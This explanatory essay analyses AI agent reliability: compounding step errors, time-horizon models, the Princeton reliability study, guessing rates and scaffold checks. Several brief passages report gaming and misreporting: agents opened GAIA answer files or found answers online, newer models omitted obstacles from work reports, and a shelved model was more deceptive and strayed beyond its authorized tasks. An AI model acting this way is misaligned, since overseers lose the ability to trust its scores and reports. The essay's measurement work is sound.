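An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

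The number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to one half is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is its accuracy on each step and ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Someone who tested the agent only on single steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point and might conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even though the agent could now handle jobs ten times as long.

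Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), and both sides of the dispute can use it. Those who expect a short route can argue that modest improvements to models will produce large gains on long tasks, while those who expect a long effort can point out that an agent that rarely errs on any one step may still fail most long jobs.

Real work departs from the formula. Some steps are harder than others, and many mistakes do no harm. An agent can also fix mistakes before they ruin the result, for example by correcting its code after a failed test. The formula is most useful as a baseline, because departures from it give clues about how agents fail.

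### The constant-failure-rate model

Task length is hard to measure in steps, because one person might describe a job as five large steps and another as 50 small ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured it by how long the task takes a person. The constant-failure-rate model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time.

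This produces the same kind of curve as radioactive decay. If the 50% horizon is *T*, the agent's chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks.

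If the 50% horizon is *T*, this formula gives a horizon of *T* × ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) for any other success rate *q*. The 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance at each of three tasks has about a 50% chance of finishing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than 14 minutes.

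Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. That counted in its favor, as did the mechanism it suggested, in which a long task is a series of smaller ones and agents rarely recover after failing one. Ord presented the curve as a rough regularity in one set of tasks.

METR's measurements show that agents' 80% horizons are shorter, relative to their 50% horizons, than the model predicts. The model predicts that the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across models, and the ratios in the table of recent models range from 4.3 to 10.3. For Mythos Preview, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours, but METR's curve gives 3.1 hours. The confidence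 intervals are wide, but the ratios for all six models are above the prediction.

### What another nine would cost

Under the constant-failure-rate model, agents become more reliable on tasks of a given length as their horizons grow. The following calculation illustrates this and is not a forecast. For an agent that is already highly reliable, cutting the failure rate on those tasks to a tenth, such as from 1% to 0.1%, requires a half-life ten times as long. That takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. Each tenfold cut in failures would therefore take about 14 months if the half-life doubles every 4.3 months, or about 23 months if it doubles every seven.

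The table applies this to an agent whose 50% horizon has just reached 16 hours. The last two columns show how many months later an agent would reach the stated success rate on 16-hour tasks.

| Success rate | Longest task for this agent | Wait at 4.3 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | none | none |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 7.0 months | 11.4 months |
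| 90% | 2.4 hours | 11.7 months | 19.0 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 26.3 months | 42.8 months |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 40.6 months | 66.1 months |

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, each added nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes the same amount of time. This resembles Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as the November 2026 reports suggest, each nine would take a year. If progress slowed, each would take longer.

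The calculation also assumes that the horizon for 99% success doubles as quickly as the horizon for 50%. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher rates, but it has not measured them. Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, most of them so short that they would be hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also be a serious problem, because if errors in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%.

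The estimated 99% horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Mythos Preview has a 99% horizon of 15 minutes under the constant-failure-rate model. Extending METR's logistic curve through its 50% and 80% horizons gives about three and a half minutes. On the logistic curve, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes 4.1 doublings of the horizon instead of 3.3. That is about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, or 29 months if it doubles every seven. Neither extension has much data behind it, so people who need 99% reliability would have to measure it on their own tasks.

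### Whether the failure rate is really constant

Evidence suggests that agents are not equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If they were, tasks of the same length would be about equally hard, which METR's data contradict. Agents would also be as accurate late in a task as at the beginning, and laboratory experiments count against that.

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, so its overall success rate on these tasks was close to one half. All runs had the same outcome on about two thirds of the tasks. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of the tasks (2 × 0.5⁶).

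A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks an agent can do. Running GPT-5 again would help with the third of tasks on which its results varied, but hardly at all with the third it always failed. Its average greatly understates its reliability on the tasks it always completed. However, it is hard for a user to know beforehand which kind of task they have.

These differences between tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall as a task goes on, even when it doesn't. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would imply 28% success on four-hour tasks, but the true figure would be 45%, because the agent would still complete most of the easier ones. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that agents become less likely to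 fail after the first hour.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In 2026, after other analysts fitted more flexible curves to METR's data, Ord concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rates decline as a task continues. Those curves add a shape parameter, which is 1 for a constant failure rate and below 1 for a declining one. In one analysis, it was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, which corresponds to 50% horizons 3.5 to 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizons. That is much closer to METR's measured ratios.

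But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that a curve fitted to many different tasks cannot reveal how the failure rate changes within any one of them. The same declining curve could come from agents whose failure rate on each task falls, stays the same or rises, depending on how much the tasks differ. The declining curve is therefore not evidence that agents get steadier as they work, though Zhao's argument does not show that the constant-failure-rate model is right either.

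Repeated runs of the same task give more evidence about how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within a task, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task four times in a row as to complete four hours of equally difficult work once. The task length at which an agent succeeds in all four runs half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis of METR's runs Zhao cites, found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Under Zhao's model, this would mean that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Ord concluded. This interpretation holds only if the opening part of a long task is as hard as a short task consisting of only that part.

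Zhao tested this requirement in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. Each model attempted the same problem at two lengths, one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, accuracy on the shared first steps was lower in the longer version, so added length can make even the start of a task harder. The longer version also put longer lists in the prompt, which seemed to cause most of the drop in one model and about half in the other.

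*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured how accuracy changes over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then told them each turn which words' numbers to add to a running total. Every step was equally easy and required no planning, so *p*ⁿ should have predicted success well. Instead, accuracy per step fell as the task continued. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even when small models had got the first step right every time.

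The researchers suspected that the models' own mistakes were influencing them. They altered the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers, and the models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Making the models larger did not remove this effect. Models trained to reason before answering did not show it, and could carry out far more steps at once.

The experiment suggests that at least one cause of failure on long tasks has become less important as developers have trained models to reason, which gives the short route some support. The test is narrow, though, because adding up numbers from a list leaves out most of what makes a long project hard. Zhao's models could also reason, but extra length still reduced their accuracy.

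The failure rate is even less constant for people. In METR's 2025 data, human professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed 6% of the time at six hours and 0.4% at 12, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which understates the contrast, because each doubling of length should square the success rate, not halve it.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. However, the average also combines professionals of different ability, which would flatten the curve just as combining easy and hard tasks does.

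### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. METR warns that they are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has goals that no program can check. In its original study, agents did worse in environments that gave no clear feedback or required them to search for information. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

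The tasks also mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an agent could have a horizon of a week in one occupation and a few minutes in another.

The human times assume someone new to the project. A new hire or freelancer could complete a two-hour task in METR's suite in two hours, while a colleague who already knew the code might need much less. An eight-hour horizon is therefore not equivalent to a day of work by an employee who already knows the project.

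OpenAI has published figures for work that its researchers actually gave to agents, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

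By October, the best models could reportedly finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Between August and October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

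Agents still improved quickly. They did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave agents, which could account for some of the difference. If the researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, the true gain was larger.

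These figures also conflict with a constant failure rate, under which doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The 46% success rate on the shorter tasks in October should then have fallen to about 21% on the longer ones, but the agents achieved 35%. On real work, as in METR's tests, length explains only part of why agents fail.

The gap looks much larger at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with data from inside two AI companies. He finds the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 177 times as long as Google's, which puts the horizon on real work at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam argues that benchmark-based forecasts have greatly overestimated what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

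Naam's ratio depends heavily on the extrapolation. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a different index, and METR did not measure it. The longest measured 80% horizon in METR's data file was 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview, which is about 15 times OpenAI's figure.

Impossible tasks also greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, perhaps because they leave out something the agent needs to know. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others. Under the constant-failure-rate model, this cuts its 80% horizon to just over a quarter of its previous length, even if the agent handles the possible requests as well as before. Better instructions might therefore close some of the gap between tests and real work without a better model. But an employee who gets a vague request can often find out what the sender meant, and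 an agent that can't do this will need someone else to prepare its work.

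## Whether reliability improves along with ability

METR's time horizons and OpenAI's success rates are averages over many attempts, so they don't show whether an agent that succeeded at a task today will succeed at it again tomorrow, or whether it can tell when it has failed. If consistency and the ability to recognize failure improve automatically as models become more capable, nobody needs to engineer them separately. To test this, a Princeton University team compared 15 models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*).

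### Four dimensions of reliability

The Princeton team took four dimensions of reliability from engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, who do not treat reliability as an average success rate. The team defined twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, cost |
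| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Success despite faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence indicate whether it succeeded? | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the consequences? | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

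The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Safety here covers only rule-breaking and damage during ordinary work. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks or whether an agent's goals match its user's.

To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times and calculate

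consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. They then average the result over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each. Agent A solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task in three of the five runs.

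| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 60% | 100% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 60% | 0% |

A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rate the two agents equally. But a team could give Agent A the six tasks it always solves, while the team would have to check everything Agent B did.

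Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all *k* runs. If an agent has the same chance *p* of success on every run and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a mathematician who needs one valid proof and can check it, but an airline that has to apply its refund policy the same way to every customer needs a high pass^k.

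An early preprint of the paper contained a mistake in the consistency formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so succeeding in four of five attempts at a task scored no higher than succeeding in three. Consistency figures quoted from the preprint are therefore too low. The final version of the paper has the corrected figures.

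### How the team tested the models

The models range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. The Princeton team tested each on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files, and each has a short answer that a program can check. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 verified tasks.

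Each agent ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. They also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In other runs, they changed the format of dates and the names of data fields, or gave tool calls a 20% chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission.

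The final version also closed three loopholes in GAIA. Some agents had been able to open a file containing the answer, recognize the benchmark from the name of a folder, or find a copy of the answers online.

### What improved and what did not

Accuracy across the 15 models ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were moderately more reliable on τ-bench and hardly more reliable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools leaves fewer ways to go wrong than the open web.

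Even so, the six most accurate models on Princeton's dashboard also have the six highest overall reliability scores, so accuracy and reliability tend to rise together. Most of the difference in reliability between strong and weak models comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84.

Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. With five runs per task, even 0.84 means an agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between a sixth and a quarter of the questions. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of answering the same question varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

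Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but the fault test was milder than its 20% initial failure rate suggests. In the published procedure, a failed call gets up to three retries, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults persist (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.1), so roughly 2% of calls fail for good.

Rewording lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA. The model with the highest overall reliability there answered 68.5% of the original questions correctly, and its rewording score of 0.77 implies about 53% on the reworded ones. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. Some of the variation may come from rewordings that change a question's difficulty. In one published example, the original asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, while the reworded version names Paris, which makes it easier.

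Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained models to be less overconfident. Rising accuracy alone could also produce some of the improvement. If an agent always reported 90% confidence, its calibration score would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 as its success rate rose from 20% to 80%, even though its confidence would still not distinguish its successes from its failures.

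Discrimination avoids this problem because it measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate model answered 79% of questions correctly but scores 0.57, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which answers to check. A model that answered only 33% correctly scores 0.80.

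Agents based on newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare.

### How far the finding reaches

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score under the consistency formula. On GAIA, the least accurate model, with 13% of answers correct, ties for the highest outcome consistency. A model with 26% correct has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as one with 76%. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, it becomes more capable, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Some of the slow progress in consistency therefore comes from the formula itself, because scores can fall when agents begin to solve harder tasks. This drawback results from the researchers' decision to use a measure that does not rise automatically with accuracy.

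They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold for each, and neither was Claude Code or Codex, so a better scaffold might change the results. The τ-bench set has 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that measuring reliability separately is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable too. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as Agent A and Agent B do.

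For consistency, the objection becomes persuasive somewhat before accuracy reaches 100%. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so an agent with accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so consistency can vary far less among agents with 99% accuracy than among those with 80%. But high accuracy on one wording of a task does not guarantee high accuracy on another, and it does not limit the damage from the remaining failures.

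There is some evidence that averages hide useful information even when average reliability is near 99.9%. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested small models on school mathematics problems whose details could be varied, and found that the rare failures were systematic, not random. By concentrating on the versions most likely to cause failure, they could estimate failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs. Systematic failures are easier to find and repair than random ones, but a user whose work resembles the bad cases will see a failure rate far above the average.

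*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, explains how they could be wrong. Accuracy might become so high that reliability stops mattering. They think this would take three to five nines of accuracy for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and they do not believe agents built on language models are on track for that. Reliability might also be improving quickly in absolute terms. If the trend at the time continued in a straight line, reliability would reach 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because, like Karpathy, they expect each nine to be about as hard as the last. They leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve every dimension of reliability or whether developers will have to work on each one separately. Much of the disagreement between the short route and the long one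 is about this question.

### Witkin's argument from the reliability gap

In *AI's Reliability Gap* (Arachne), Nathan Witkin uses the Princeton results in a broader argument about jobs. Witkin thinks people who expect AI to soon replace most office workers have confused what models can do at their best with what they typically do. Developers mostly test models on isolated, well-defined tasks because these are easy to score, and forecasters extrapolate from the results. Witkin notes that a widely used index from the research group Epoch AI deliberately takes each model's highest score on each benchmark. Witkin proposes a similar index for reliability.

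Witkin also cites ten recent benchmarks to show that agents are currently unreliable. One of them, HiL-Bench, removes information an agent needs and tests whether the agent asks for it. Given three attempts, models solved 75% to 89% of tasks with complete information but only 4% to 24% when something was missing. In another, SusVibes, the best agent's code worked for 73% of tasks and was secure for 29%.

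Only three of the ten report how often an agent succeeds on every run of a task, and two of those show opposite patterns. On τ-bench Banking, a customer support test, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% of single runs and solved about 21% of tasks four times out of four. If it had had a 37% chance of success on each run of every task, it would have solved only about 2% of tasks all four times, so there must have been some tasks it could do reliably. On TaxBench, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on about 78% of single runs and solved about 29% of tasks five times out of five. An independent 78% chance on each run would give the same result (0.78⁵ ≈ 0.29), but any difference in difficulty between tasks should have raised the figure. Either the model was exceptionally inconsistent, or somebody calculated the 29% from the 78% instead of counting repeated successes.

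The other seven benchmarks mostly report success rates, which measure capability by Witkin's definition. Designers also prefer tasks that are hard for current models. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its test of factual knowledge, it removed questions that had become too easy. Witkin's observation that no model is close to 90% on the ten benchmarks therefore partly reflects which benchmarks people build. Newer models still fall well short of 90% on difficult professional work, though. The best pass rate on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries, is 45.9%, achieved by Gemini 4 Carbon.

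Witkin is less certain that agents will stay unreliable, and says nobody can argue this with real confidence. Witkin says benchmark scores have risen roughly in a straight line while the effective computing power behind them grew about tenfold a year, and that shortages of money and electricity may slow the growth in computing power. Witkin doubts that reinforcement learning will help much outside mathematics and coding, and says many businesses change faster than developers can train models for them. Witkin also finds that progress on τ-bench Banking and on FACTS, a test of factual accuracy, has been slower than progress on a general index of AI ability.

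That comparison is weak evidence, because points on different tests are not equivalent. Another of Witkin's reasons looks weaker now. The US government had suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Witkin thought similar restrictions might keep later models from the public. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was publicly available and led Artificial Analysis' index. The uneven value of reinforcement learning, which Karpathy also stressed, is a stronger reason to doubt that reliability will improve everywhere at once.

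### How often newer models guess

The newest model in the Princeton study came out in May 2026. For later models, there is evidence on the narrower question of how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis asks models questions on a broad range of topics. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The October figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

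| Model | Month tested | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra also gave more correct answers than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it combines wide knowledge with a strong tendency to guess. Both affect how often a user gets a wrong answer. Suppose one model answers 65% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. About 24% of the answers the first model gives will be wrong, compared with 4% for the second, even though the first answers more questions correctly.

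These results support the Princeton team's view that capability and reliability are separate. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on the firm's overall index, but its guessing rate was nearly three times as high. A low guessing rate is no sign of ability either, since the lowest in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

They fit less well with the claim that reliability has reached a plateau across the industry. The Princeton team found that models from different companies clustered together, but these guessing rates differ by a factor of almost 15. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement to less guessing, which suggests that developers can reduce guessing when they try. The firm also publishes a score that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones; a score of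 zero means equal numbers of each. In an early round reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the best of 40 models scored 13 and only four scored above zero. The best score has since risen to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, although the firm has changed some of the questions. Much of that gain may come from models knowing more. The test also uses single questions, without tools or repeated runs, so it cannot show whether agents have become more consistent.

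### The release OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's recent models show that a new version can improve overall but get worse in one respect. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' overall index but lost 14 on a test of questions about existing code, because it more often left out key facts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A person who relies on an agent's report of its work would have less warning that something was wrong.

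OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in October 2026. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

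The Princeton team measured rule-keeping, which resembles staying within authorized tasks, but did not study deception. The shelved model is a counterexample to the steady improvement in rule-keeping that the team found, but it supports the broader finding that a newer model is not automatically more dependable. It also suggests that public trends may look better than progress inside the companies, because a model that fails such tests may never reach an outside benchmark.

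One model from one company is not enough evidence to show how common this is. But in this case the developer did make dependable behavior a condition of release, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, even though this delayed the next Astra model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay was about seven weeks at most.

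## How the software around a model makes an agent work

The Princeton team used a single scaffold for each benchmark, so its results don't measure how much more reliable the same model could be with better software. Besides the basic loop of tool calls, scaffolds for real work include records kept outside the model's context, checks, retries, checkpoints, permissions, and ways to divide a job among several agents.

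The camps disagree about how many of these parts agents will still need as models improve.

### Records outside the context

On a long job, the scaffold has to keep some information outside the context window. It can save the user's instructions, the plan, test results and notes about failed attempts, usually in ordinary files, and return the relevant parts to the model later. Without these records, an agent might retry a fix that failed hours earlier.

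When the context window fills up, the simplest scaffolds delete the oldest messages, which may include the original instructions. Others use compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why a fix failed. If each summary preserved 95% of the important details, about 60% would survive ten rounds. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes that carry over from one window to the next without repeated summarizing. However, the model may later treat a mistaken note as an established fact.

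Giving a model more text does not always help. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, an account of a production system at Salesforce, Sharma and Hegde write that every instruction and example competes with the rest for the model's attention. Their team got better results by storing specialized instructions separately and loading them only when the agent needed them.

Some useful records are as simple as setup instructions. In May 2025, Microsoft's .NET team began trying GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the millions of lines of code that run .NET programs. According to a summary by daily.dev, proper setup instructions raised the agent's success rate from 41.7% to about 71%. The experiment lasted ten months, so other changes may account for part of the gain.

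### What memory did for scores on ARC-AGI-3

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games has to remember what it has worked out about the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

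OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra on a set of unpublished games, using two scaffolds. Its standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table shows the score and approximate cost at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

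| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap between the scaffolds at maximum effort is almost as large. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard scaffold at maximum effort. This suggests that the standard scaffold lost something useful besides private reasoning. With the adapter, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on games it solved with both scaffolds.

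The ability to solve the games must have come from Astra, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and mostly gives the model back what it has already produced. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* nevertheless credits the scaffold with the higher score. The comparison shows that poor memory software can hide an ability the model already has.

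ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the standard scaffold, because that scaffold provides all the necessary information and the model only has to write down what matters. Whether Astra's lower score counts against AGI therefore depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with its memory software. An employer would probably care only about how the two perform together.

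Strands Agents, which develops scaffold software, reports an even larger increase for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. It was testing its own product, so its result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's.

### Checks

A check accepts or rejects the agent's output before the job continues. A format rule can reject a payment request with no account number, but it can't detect a valid number that belongs to the wrong customer. A test can run code and compare the result with the right answer, if somebody has supplied one. A second model can review work that no program can score, though it may accept a plausible mistake.

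Checks are valuable partly because they stop errors from accumulating. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes only 37% of 100-step jobs. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent always succeeds when it redoes a rejected step. The failure rate per step then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent finishes the job 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

More generally, if *p* is the agent's accuracy on each step and *c* is the share of errors that the check catches, the chance of completing *n* steps is

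success rate = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

A check that catches nine in ten errors would cut failures as much as about a year of model improvement at the fastest growth in time horizons reported for 2026.

A check helps much less when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose half of all errors are shared mistakes, such as both misreading an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If the check catches none of these and nine in ten of the others, it catches 45% of all errors.

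| Check on a 100-step job at 99% accuracy | Job success |
|---|---|
| No check | 37% |
| Catches half of all errors | 61% |
| Catches nine errors in ten | 90% |
| Catches 99 errors in 100 | 99% |
| Misses every shared mistake, catches nine in ten of the rest | 58% |
| Catches nine in ten, but 40 of the steps have no check | 63% |

Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spots would raise the 58% only to 60%. Even if that reviewer caught every mistake outside those blind spots, the figure could not rise above 61%. A second reviewer whose errors were independent would raise the 90% to 99%. This is a reason to combine different kinds of check, such as a test and a model from another company, before adding more copies of the same one. GitHub Copilot's Rubber Duck feature, for example, has a model from one family critique the work of a model from another.

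The assumption that every redo succeeds also matters. If the agent corrected only half of the errors the check caught, it would finish the job 58% of the time, the same as with the shared mistakes. But the check would have flagged about four fifths of the failures, so the scaffold could stop the job or ask for help, which it couldn't do with shared mistakes because the check would miss them.

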